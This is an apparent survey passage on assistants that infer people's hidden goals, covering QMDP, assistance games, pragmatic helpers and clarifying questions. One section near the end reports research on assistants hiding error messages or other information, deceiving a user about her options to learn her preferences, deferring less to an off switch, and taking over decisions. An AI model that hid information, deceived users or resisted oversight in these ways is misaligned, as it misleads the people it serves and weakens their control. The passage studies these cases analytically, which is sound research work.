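Waiting has no advantage when wrong help is harmless. Fern and colleagues studied a case in which the assistant makes a suggestion before each of the person's actions, and the person accepts it if it suits the goal and otherwise ignores it. A simple strategy is to suggest the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals. Each rejection then rules out at least half of those goals, so with 48 equally likely goals, the person will reject at most five suggestions.

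Twelve graduate students tested such an assistant in a game where they walked through a grid of rooms to fetch things like wood or gold, and the assistant opened doors for them. With its help, they needed 51% to 55% fewer actions than the minimum possible without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that was given the goal would have saved 78%. Opening the wrong door was no worse than doing nothing, so waiting never had an advantage.

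### The QMDP shortcut

Exact planning is too slow for most practical assistants, so Fern and colleagues used a shortcut called QMDP. For each possible goal, the assistant calculates how good an action would be if it knew that this was the goal. It then averages these values according to its belief:

value of an action = Σ P(goal) × Q(goal, action).

Here Q is the long-run value of taking the action and then behaving perfectly for that goal. The formula accounts for the helper's present uncertainty but assumes that all of it will vanish after the next step.

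QMDP assumes that the helper will know the goal next turn, so it never chooses an action just to gain information. Suppose that the helper in the kitchen is 70% sure that the woman wants tea. Acting now has an expected value of 1, while helping with the goal known is worth 4. Each turn of delay subtracts 0.5, so QMDP values waiting at 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Asking also takes a turn and carries a further penalty of 1, so QMDP values it at 2.5. Asking always scores lower than waiting by exactly the penalty for the question, because the helper expects to learn the goal either way. If the woman stands still, the helper will make the same calculation on the next turn and keep waiting.

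QMDP does allow a helper to hedge between goals. The averaging assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* used it to keep two likely goals within reach. QMDP works well when the person's own actions soon reveal the goal, as Fern and colleagues expected in their tasks. In simulations of the door game, searching up to three steps ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but increased the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. Fern and colleagues didn't include questions in their experiments, but they thought a little look-ahead would be enough to handle them. The helper would have to consider what it would do after each possible answer, as in the threshold calculation.

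### When parents take over

Sometimes the helper knows the goal but doesn't know whether the person can reach it alone. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models this problem for a parent watching a child struggle with a task such as opening a box. At each moment, the parent can let the child try again or take over and finish the task. The parent can't directly observe the child's skill, which is the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

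The model represents the parent's belief about this chance with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). Each failure adds 1 to b, which lowers the average. A success ends the task, so a stays the same while the parent is deciding.

If the child succeeds, the parent receives a reward R, which includes the child's learning and sense of accomplishment. Taking over gives a smaller reward T, and each attempt costs c in time and frustration. With m = a/(a + b), the value of the parent's position after a given number of failures is

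V(b) = max{ −c + m × R + (1 − m) × V(b + 1), T }.

The first option is to let the child continue and the second is to take over. V(b) depends on V(b + 1), the value after one more failure, so Shachnai and colleagues work backwards. They assume that the parent will take over after some large number of failures, then calculate the value after one failure fewer, and so on to the start.

Suppose the parent begins with Beta(1, 1), which treats every level of skill as equally likely. The child's success is worth 10, taking over is worth 6 and each attempt reduces the total by 1.2.

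| Failures so far | Expected chance of success | Value of continuing | Value of taking over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | −1.2 + 5 + 1/2 × 6.13 = 6.87 | 6 | Continue |
| 1 | 1/3 | −1.2 + 3.33 + 2/3 × 6 = 6.13 | 6 | Continue |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1.2 + 2.5 + 3/4 × 6 = 5.80 | 6 | Take over |

The parent therefore takes over after the second failure. How likely this is depends on the child's actual skill. A child who succeeds on half of all attempts will fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and one who succeeds on a fifth of them 64% of the time. The formula penalizes every attempt, whereas the paper describes a penalty only for failures. If only failures were penalized, the parent in the example would wait for a third failure.

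When the rewards and costs stay the same, the recursion implies that another attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success, multiplied by the extra reward for the child's own success, exceeds its cost. Here that means a chance above 1.2/4 = 0.3. The parent has no reason to wait just to learn more about the child's skill, because a success ends the task and a failure only makes another attempt look worse.

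Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents at a children's museum, whose four- and five-year-olds had to put on hockey gear for the first time. The researchers divided the task into 11 steps, such as fastening a strap on a shin guard, and counted the steps that parents completed for their children. They measured the difficulty of each step by how long it had taken 20 other children working alone. Half of the parents read a note saying that getting dressed teaches children skills such as problem-solving, and the other half read that it helps children engage with the museum.

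Parents took over more often when a step was harder and when they considered their child less capable, and less often when they had read the note about learning. Difficulty affected parents with little confidence in their child, but had no detectable effect on the most confident parents. The note's effect varied with confidence in a similar way, although the evidence for this was weaker.

These results fit the idea that parents weigh the chance of success against costs and rewards, but they support the full model less strongly. Parents rated their child's ability after the task, so some may have given a low rating because they had just needed to help. The comparison with simpler models was mainly visual, and a model with no information about skill can't reproduce an effect of skill.

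The fitted numbers are also hard to take literally. A child's success is worth 1 in the control group and 21 in the learning group. If a step took other children 20 seconds on average, then in the model a parent who rated their child 3 out of 5 puts the child's chance of success at about 1 in 8,000 each second, which means the step would take the child more than two hours on average.

### Teachers who ask more than they need to

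Parents in this model can only watch. In *Ask or Tell*, Osborn Popp and Gureckis (2020) studied people who could also ask questions. Fifty participants guided a computer "student" in building a tower from a red, a blue and a green block. They knew the student's blocks were in one of two arrangements, but couldn't see which. They lost 1 point each time they asked a question, such as whether the red block was on the table, or told the student to move a block. They lost 2 points if the move was impossible. When participants ended the round, they gained 10 points if the tower was right and lost 10 if it was wrong.

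An instruction can sometimes remove the uncertainty without a question. Suppose the red block is on top of either the blue one or the green one, and the finished tower needs red at the bottom. The instruction "Move the red block onto the table" is a necessary step in both cases and leaves all three blocks on the table, so asking first would lose a point for no benefit.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis chose ten problems and solved them with a planning program that ran a million simulations before each action. The program began with a question on five of them. People began with a question 82.6% of the time and scored lower than the program on all ten.

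People adjusted their questions to the student. In a second experiment, one student ignored 20% of instructions, and participants kept asking questions throughout the round to check what it had done. Another student followed every instruction exactly but gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. Participants often asked this student a second question before giving any instructions, and some asked about the starting arrangement even when the screen already showed it.

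Osborn Popp and Gureckis suggest that people ask unnecessary questions because they dislike uncertainty or feel that teaching should start with finding out what the student knows. The stakes were also low, since an unnecessary question took one point off the score in a game with a bonus of at most 50 cents. Outside the game, these questions may be worthwhile because they are polite or catch a problem the teacher hadn't thought of.

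People don't always ask too many questions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in a building task and found that people rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. They usually guessed, and sometimes had to sort out the confusion later. Guessing may have been reasonable if a misplaced block was easy to move. Language models given the same instructions sometimes asked.

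### Do language models ask?

Language models often answer a vague request without asking what it means, even when they can recognise that it is vague. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as who played Annie, where the answer depends on the film. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models only had to answer the questions, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less often when given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

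Most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than the first figure suggests. All the models tested are now old, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest. A model can also be right to answer an ambiguous factual question without first asking for clarification, since a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds of the user's time and the model can give the answer for each meaning.

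A wrong guess wastes more time when an assistant spends a long time on a task. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. They first studied how three junior researchers had reworded requests after getting an unsatisfactory report. Their first requests often left out the scope of the question, the precise technical terms or the kind of answer the researcher wanted. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from the requests in three standard tests and scored the resulting reports against the original requests.

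The table shows the results for the vaguest requests, with ranges across the three tests.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did neither | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% | 26–65% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% | 36–63% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% | 40–60% |

GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions most often, but when only the scope was missing, it asked at most 1.7% of the time. One request was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients whose tonsils had been removed. When the request no longer mentioned tonsils, DR Tulu's report was largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents' citations were about as accurate for vague requests as for complete ones, so checking the citations wouldn't reveal that a report addressed the wrong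 question.

In three of the four kinds of vague request, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents noticed a gap mainly when the request was especially unclear. Stating an assumption does at least let the user see what went wrong.

The experiment had no user to answer questions, and the agents weren't told that requests might be incomplete, so it measures what the agents do by default, not how well they can ask. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 have since appeared. But the low rates of asking are still hard to justify by the threshold calculation, because answering a question takes a few seconds, while a report on the wrong subject wastes all the work on the task.

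### Which questions are useful?

An assistant that asks more often won't necessarily help more. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a traveller choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers may have a high information gain, meaning that the answer greatly reduces uncertainty about the person, but it has no value for this decision because it can't affect the choice. It would be more useful to ask when they need to arrive, since the answer could determine which flight is better.

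*Asking What Matters* (2026), by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, reports that removing details from descriptions of software problems reduced a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details about the error, such as the message the program displayed, were the most closely linked to success. They seemed to matter more than a description of what the program should do, though the sample was too small to be sure of this ranking. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a similar study, found that agents given incomplete descriptions performed up to 74% better when they could interact with a user.

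The user also has to be able to answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues contrast asking which web address appears in an error message with asking which internal error-handling logic failed. Someone reporting a fault can usually answer the first question, but answering the second requires the diagnosis they want the assistant to make. Extra questions often did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse, because they added irrelevant material.

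### Training assistants to ask

Su and Cardie suggest that models rarely ask questions because their training rewards replies that people rate as helpful, which favours direct answers. Several projects have instead rewarded models for asking questions that lead to a better result.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask about details that matter for success and that users are likely to know. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for the much larger GPT-5, and the coding agent solved about 37% of the tasks whichever model asked the questions. The "user" was another copy of GPT-5 that could see the full problem description.

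Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to ask questions about the picture a user wants from an image generator. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model questioned a simulated user and earned a reward for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask any, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, which shows that the gain came from asking better questions.

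They then tested the model with 76 people, who each tried to recreate six photographs and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.90 questions and 534 seconds before training. Their pictures were also closer to the originals. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and the conversations contained more words overall, so part of the improvement came from asking for more at once. The participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas real users often don't know exactly what they want.

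This training taught the model what to ask but not when to stop. The reward didn't penalize questions, and in the study with people, the participants decided when to end the conversation. In simulations where the model could end the conversation itself, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

Huang and colleagues trained an assistant to make that decision too. During training, they restart a conversation from the same point several times. In some versions the assistant asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something else. They compare the average final results, minus any penalty the test applies for interaction, and call the difference the residual query value. A second, smaller model learns to predict this value, and the assistant asks the most promising question only if its predicted value is above zero.

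Residual query value depends on how the assistant uses the answer, unlike the ordinary value of information. A perfect decision-maker can't lose by receiving free information, but a real assistant may ignore or misunderstand an answer. The value of a question also changes during training, because the assistant may get better at using answers or at managing without them. Huang and colleagues therefore kept updating the predictions as the assistant trained, which gave better average results than fixed predictions in all six comparisons.

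Their assistant, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, had the highest average score in all ten test settings. Its largest lead over the next-best method was 13.2 percentage points, in travel planning. But training requires replaying a conversation with and without a question, which is possible only with simulated users. The assistant therefore learns how much a question bothers people from a penalty the designers chose.

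## What changes when the person knows the helper is watching?

The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues treats the person's behaviour as fixed, but people who know that a helper is watching may change what they do. Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants tea, and a robot is ready to finish whatever she starts. She could start with the kettle or the teabags, and neither order is faster. Taking out the teabags first would make her goal clearer, because people also fill kettles for coffee. If she chose to do this partly to show the robot her goal, it would be a pedagogic action. The robot learns more from such actions if it uses pragmatic inference, assuming that she chose them to be informative.

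### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a two-player game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an engineering method that infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, much as inverse planning does. The paper identifies two problems with using this method to build a helper. First, a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee every morning should not start wanting coffee itself. Second, the method assumes that people do tasks as efficiently as they can, but making coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot is a poor way to teach it. The person would teach it better by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare coffee is and letting it try.

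Their game, now usually called an assistance game, has these parts:

- a set of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the helper;
- a transition function, which now depends on both players' actions;
- a set of possible goals, each described by a parameter θ, whose true value only the person sees;
- a reward function, shared by both players, which depends on the state, both actions and θ;
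- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know;
- a discount factor.

In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. Nobody has to tell the person to teach or the helper to learn, because both increase their shared reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot expects her to make whatever she likes best.

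| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she made two staples, the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers them, since most values of θ below 0.5 are well below it. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, when every choice is equally good.

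In a larger simulation, a person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to find the valuable places on its own. The efficient demonstration went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited other good places as well. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. It did best when it assumed the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and if it expects perfection, many different goals predict the same path.

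The person in this simulation was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its actions. Real people may not know this. The theory has the same weakness, because the best pair of policies is the one the two players would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the person learned her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

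Finding the best pair is also difficult. When both players have private information throughout a game, the known general methods take doubly exponential time. In this game only the goal is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the problem to a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator who gives both players their instructions. The helper then needs to track only the current state and its belief about the goal. But at each step the coordinator has to tell the person what to do for every possible goal, so with 5 actions and 48 goals it would have more than 10³³ sets of instructions to choose from. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that the few early studies that solved assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer.

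### Learning and helping in one process

Developers often train AI systems by first learning a reward function from people's behaviour or judgements, and then training the system to maximise it. In *Benefits of assistance over reward learning*, Shah and colleagues (2020) argue that an assistance game is better because it combines these two stages. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), they prefer this because a single policy then controls both learning and acting, which allows useful behaviour such as teaching and active learning to emerge.

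In the kitchen, a helper that must finish learning before it acts would wait until it knew whether the woman wanted tea or coffee. A helper that can learn while it acts would put the kettle on immediately, since both drinks need hot water, and then watch which jar she reached for. It would also know which questions were worth asking, so it wouldn't ask how she takes her coffee if there was none in the house.

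In principle, combining learning and acting can't make the result worse, because a helper in an assistance game can still choose to only learn for a while before acting. This argument assumes perfect play. A real system may fail to find a good policy in the harder combined problem, and separate stages let designers inspect the learned reward before anything acts on it.

Some evidence suggests that the useful behaviour does emerge. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game developed ways to share information, look for it and answer questions.

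### A ceiling on what one action can reveal

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac proved that a helper can miss the goal, even when the person makes no mistakes, if it ignores the possibility that the person is teaching it. Such a helper is called literal because it assumes people act as they would if they were alone.

In one example, a person and a robot add to a stack of two blocks. The person places one block, then the robot places one. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. To get the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side, but for the tall shape she can put it in either place and leave the other to the robot.

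Suppose she is perfectly reliable and picks at random when several actions are equally good. Let k be the number of best actions for her true goal and m the number for the rival goal, and suppose that she takes an action that is best for both. The probability of this action is 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. If the helper's belief in the true goal was b, Bayes' rule raises it to

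(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

This is the highest belief the literal helper can reach after such an action, and it is always below 1 because the rival goal also explains the action. When every best action for the true goal is also best for the rival, the person can't avoid this limit by choosing a different best action.

If she wants the wide shape, then k = 1 and m = 2. A robot that starts with a belief of 0.25 in the wide shape raises that belief to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4 after she puts her block at the side. It still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have ruled out the wide shape and put its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. So she can't get the wide shape whatever she does, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial belief in the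 wide shape is below 1/3.

The calculation assumes no noise in her behaviour, so noise doesn't cause the ceiling. The ceiling applies to one action at a time. If she could make the same kind of choice again, the odds of the wide shape would double each time, and the robot's belief in it would rise from 0.40 to 0.57 and then to 0.73. But in the block example, the robot places the last block before she gets another turn.

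### How pedagogic action removes the ceiling

The two moves look equally good to a person who wants the tall shape and expects to finish it alone, but not once she considers how the robot will respond. Lazarski and Fisac model this by starting with a person who acts as if alone and a literal helper that interprets her actions on that assumption. They then model a person who chooses her action by predicting what the literal helper will do, and finally a pragmatic helper that expects her to choose this way.

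Suppose that each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, and that the literal helper chooses by softmax with β = 1. It starts with the same belief of 0.25 in the wide shape. If she puts her block at the side, the helper will put its own at the side with probability 0.40. If she puts hers on top, the helper will put its own on top with probability 0.88. The table shows the expected total for both blocks.

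| Her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put her block on top, because the literal helper is then more likely to finish the job correctly. A person who wants the wide shape should still put hers at the side. Because each action now goes with only one goal, a pragmatic helper that sees a block at the side can conclude that the person wants the wide shape, even if that goal seemed unlikely beforehand.

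This conclusion is certain only if she always picks the better action. If she instead chooses by softmax over the values in the table, the pragmatic helper's belief in the wide shape rises from 0.25 to 0.40 when her β is 1, to 0.55 when it is 2 and to 0.99 when it is 10. So she has to be fairly reliable before the pragmatic helper's belief exceeds 0.40, the highest the literal helper's can reach.

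The argument also depends on imagining a literal helper that sometimes makes mistakes. If it always took the action it thought best, it would build the tall shape after either move, and she would again have no reason to prefer one move. Lazarski and Fisac show that her preference shrinks exponentially as the imagined helper becomes more reliable. With the helper's β at 10, a person who wants the tall shape gains only 0.04 by putting her block on top, which a perfect reasoner would act on but a real person probably wouldn't notice.

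The pragmatic helper can identify any goal after one action only if no two goals share a best action for the person. Lazarski and Fisac add a second condition, that the pair can still do as well when the person has to signal her goal as they could if the helper had known it from the start. When both conditions hold and the players are perfectly rational, this one round of reasoning produces the best possible pair of policies for the whole game. The QMDP shortcut is then correct to assume that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. A program can check the conditions and find the policies in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player.

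These conditions are hard to meet. The person needs at least as many different actions as there are goals, so 48 goals would take at least 48 possible first moves, each ideal for its goal. The office supplies example doesn't meet them, because the person gives up a little value to signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave open what to do when an action identifies a group of goals instead of a single one, which is probably the usual case. They tested their method only by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

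### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic helper can go wrong if the person has no intention of teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows the pavement is always allowed and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is teaching would walk on it to show this, while a person who isn't teaching might take either route. A robot that assumes it is being taught could therefore see someone take the pavement and wrongly conclude that the grass is forbidden.

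Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that the grass is allowed, and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers its belief to 33%. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because it assumes the person is teaching it, and a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If the person was just going for a walk, the pragmatic robot has ruled out something that may well be true.

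Milli and Dragan proved that wrongly assuming that people are teaching is never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't. The proof compares four pairs in any game with a shared payoff:

1. A pragmatic helper with a teaching person does at least as well as a literal helper with a teaching person, because the pragmatic helper's policy is the best response to teaching.
2. A literal helper with a teaching person does at least as well as a literal helper with a person who isn't teaching, because the teacher has adapted her behaviour to that helper.
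3. A literal helper with a person who isn't teaching does at least as well as a pragmatic helper with the same person, because the literal helper's policy is the best response to her.

They then tested both kinds of robot on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or lose the player points, so the robot had eight possibilities to choose between. Some participants earned points only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The literal robot identified the safe colours more accurately in both groups, although its lead was not statistically significant when people were trying to teach.

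This is surprising, since the pragmatic robot used a model of teaching that cognitive scientists had fitted to the same people. One reason is that some people who were asked to teach didn't do so as the model predicted. The teaching model described 70% of them better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic robot was still right 90% of the time, which would have been enough to beat the literal robot. The participants must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

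A better model of people didn't solve the problem either. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour. It predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's conclusions were no more accurate. They proved that this can happen, and their proof is easy to apply to the kitchen. Suppose the woman wanted tea on three occasions and a snack on six, and opened the cupboard on a third of each. A helper that knows how often she opens the cupboard in each case, but wrongly assumes that she wants tea half the time, will still consider tea and a snack equally likely when she opens it. A second helper makes the same assumption, but also wrongly thinks she opens the cupboard on two thirds of her snack occasions. It will be 67% sure that she wants a snack, which is correct because its two errors cancel out. If both helpers knew how often she wanted each,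 the one with the accurate model would do better in this example, so the proof is a weaker argument against accurate models than it first appears.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over what happens, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The block example shows both sides of the disagreement. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape and the robot knows this. The table shows how many people would get the shape they wanted if everyone were perfectly reliable.

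| | Nobody teaches | Everybody teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal helper | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic helper | 62.5% | 100% |

When nobody teaches, half of the people who want the tall shape put their block at the side, and the pragmatic helper infers the wrong goal for them. This agrees with Milli and Dragan's proof. The pragmatic helper does better overall once more than a third of people teach.

The two helpers also fail different people. The literal helper fails everyone who wants the wide shape, and they can do nothing about it. The pragmatic helper fails some of those who want the tall shape, but they could avoid this by putting their block on top. That is a good reason to prefer the pragmatic helper when people use it often enough to learn how it responds. Being able to avoid the error is little help to someone who meets the robot once and doesn't know that it treats their choices as signals.

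It isn't clear how often people teach without being asked, though the revealing first moves in Kumar and Steyvers's block game suggest that some do. In the data that Milli and Dragan used, teachers showed a route to a learner who would act later, in a different grid. A person working alongside a robot can see its mistakes and adapt, so she might learn to teach it better than those teachers did.

### How well can two learners do?

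The players in these games know how to interpret each other, or can work it out by reasoning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who have to learn to interpret each other from experience, over many rounds. The person's preference may change from round to round, and only she ever sees it. In each round, she takes an action, the assistant responds, and both receive the same reward, which the assistant sees.

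Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair with the best they could have done using fixed policies:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned).

In a fixed pair, one rule determines the person's action for each preference, and another determines the assistant's response to each action. The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most over all the rounds. A fraction α below 1 makes the comparison less strict, while at α = 1 the person and assistant have to match the best pair in full.

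The number of possible pairs grows exponentially with the size of the game, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. With 10 preferences, 5 actions for the person and 20 responses for the assistant, there are about 31 trillion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for such games. Their methods bring the average regret per round towards zero when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

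The person follows an algorithm that repeatedly works out a good plan for both players, carries out her half and changes the plan as rarely as possible. The assistant runs a separate learning program for each of her actions to find which response earns the most and adapt when that changes. The only thing the assistant needs to know about the game is which responses it can give. The average regret falls fairly slowly. Halving it takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a change of plan.

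Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that computers can solve quickly using random choices, and NP contains many problems that seem much harder. Few computer scientists expect the two to be equal.

The proof uses games in which the person's actions serve only as signals. Suppose the woman has two buttons, and the robot can bring one of three trays in response to each. One tray has tea, toast and jam, another has coffee, cake and fruit, and the third has tea, toast, coffee and cake. Each time, she wants one of the six items, and she wants each equally often. The robot should assign a tray to each button so that the two trays cover as many items as possible. The first two trays cover all six. If the robot starts with the fullest tray, it covers only five, whichever tray it adds.

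With many trays and buttons, finding the best combination is a hard problem called maximum coverage. Repeatedly adding the tray that covers the most new items works well because, with k buttons, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best k trays. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left. This is 25% for two buttons and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of buttons grows. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient method can guarantee a fraction smaller than 1/e for all numbers of buttons unless P = NP, which is unlikely. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed how to turn any maximum coverage problem into an assistance game, so assistance games are at least as hard.

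Real assistants may achieve more than 63% of what is possible, because this is a worst-case result and many games are much easier than the hardest ones. If the woman had a separate button for each item, the robot could bring the right tray every time, and speech gives a person far more signals than buttons do. The pair also achieves the best possible result in games that meet Lazarski and Fisac's conditions. Very small games are easy too, because a computer can try every combination. The limit comes from the amount of computation, so an assistant with unlimited time could exceed it.

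The 63% guarantee is relative to the best fixed policies, so people may be satisfied less than 63% of the time. If those policies satisfy a person in only half of the rounds because she has too few signals, the guarantee covers only about 32% of rounds. It also requires the person to follow the algorithm designed for her, which real people won't do.

The guarantee also assumes that the preferences don't depend on how the players act. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that if an opponent could choose each preference after studying the previous rounds, the players could do permanently worse than the best fixed policies. In a game with three preferences and two signals, the opponent could limit them to succeeding in half of the rounds on average, while the best fixed policies would have succeeded in at least two thirds. People's wishes may change in response to an assistant, even though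 they aren't chosen to defeat it, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

### When each side sees different things

In these games, only the person knows her goal, and both players see everything else. In practice, an assistant may have read documents that the person hasn't seen, and she may know things about her work that it can't observe. Emmons and colleagues study this as a partially observable assistance game, in which each player receives separate observations of the world. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goal would ever have reason to hide information from her.

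In simple cases, the best assistant reveals its failures. Suppose that an assistant installs some software for an experiment, and that the installation works half the time. Running the experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without error messages, the person should skip the experiment, since running it would lose 0.5 on average. If the assistant turns on error messages, she can skip the experiment only when the installation has failed, and gain 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, which earlier researchers found can reward systems for hiding error messages.

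Hiding information can help when the assistant knows something the person doesn't. For example, a person wants to install one of ten versions of a program. Only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work but can only remove versions from the list she sees. It should remove the ones that won't work, so that she can choose any that remain. If she knows the assistant does this, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one.

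This reason for hiding things disappears if the assistant can tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant that can send messages freely never needs to hide anything from a person who responds in the best way. They think hiding could still be useful in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

An assistant might also mislead a person to find out what she wants. Emmons and colleagues describe someone choosing between two computers for a job. Both have the same kind of processor, so her choice wouldn't show which kind she prefers. The assistant could make one appear to have a different kind, see which she picks, and use this when it chooses for her later. Unlike the shortened list, this gives her false information about her options. They proved that such deception is unnecessary if she and the assistant can send each other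 messages freely, and asking her seems much better than deceiving her unless the assistant would have to ask constantly.

The third reason comes from softmax choice. A person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she treats it as worth 4, while the full manual also gives the exact value. With β = 1, she earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she knows that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is also harder to understand, but their calculation doesn't include this. The summary's advantage is small and depends on softmax describing her errors accurately.

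Another simulation had a person choose one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two qualities. She could see one of them, and only the assistant could see the other, for some of the products. The assistant could hide products but not recommend them. When it had no information of its own, hiding anything made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to the point where she lost too much of her own information. If she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant making the choice for her. An assistant that underestimated how well she chooses would therefore take over decisions she could have made better herself.

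Giving the person more information can make an assistant less willing to defer to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* studies an AI system that can either act or let a person decide whether to switch it off. The system always has a reason to defer if she knows everything it knows, but has none if it knows everything she knows. In some cases between these extremes, it defers less when she has more information or when it has less.

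## Do assistants that model the person's goal help more?

Much of the work on assistance games consists of proofs and small examples, which can't show whether modelling a person's goal makes an assistant more useful. To test this, researchers have built assistants that model the goal and compared them with others that ignore it, guess it only once or imitate human helpers. In many of these tests the "person" being helped was a program, which matters when interpreting the results.

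Several of the experiments report the speedup, which measures how much faster someone finishes a task with the helper than without:

speedup = (time alone ÷ time with the helper) − 1.

If setting a table takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help, the speedup is 25%, although the help saved only 20% of the steps. A helper that halves the time has a speedup of 100%, and one that makes the task take longer has a negative speedup. In simulated homes, researchers often count steps instead of seconds, so the time a helper spends computing before each step doesn't lower its speedup.

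### Early helpers in simulated homes

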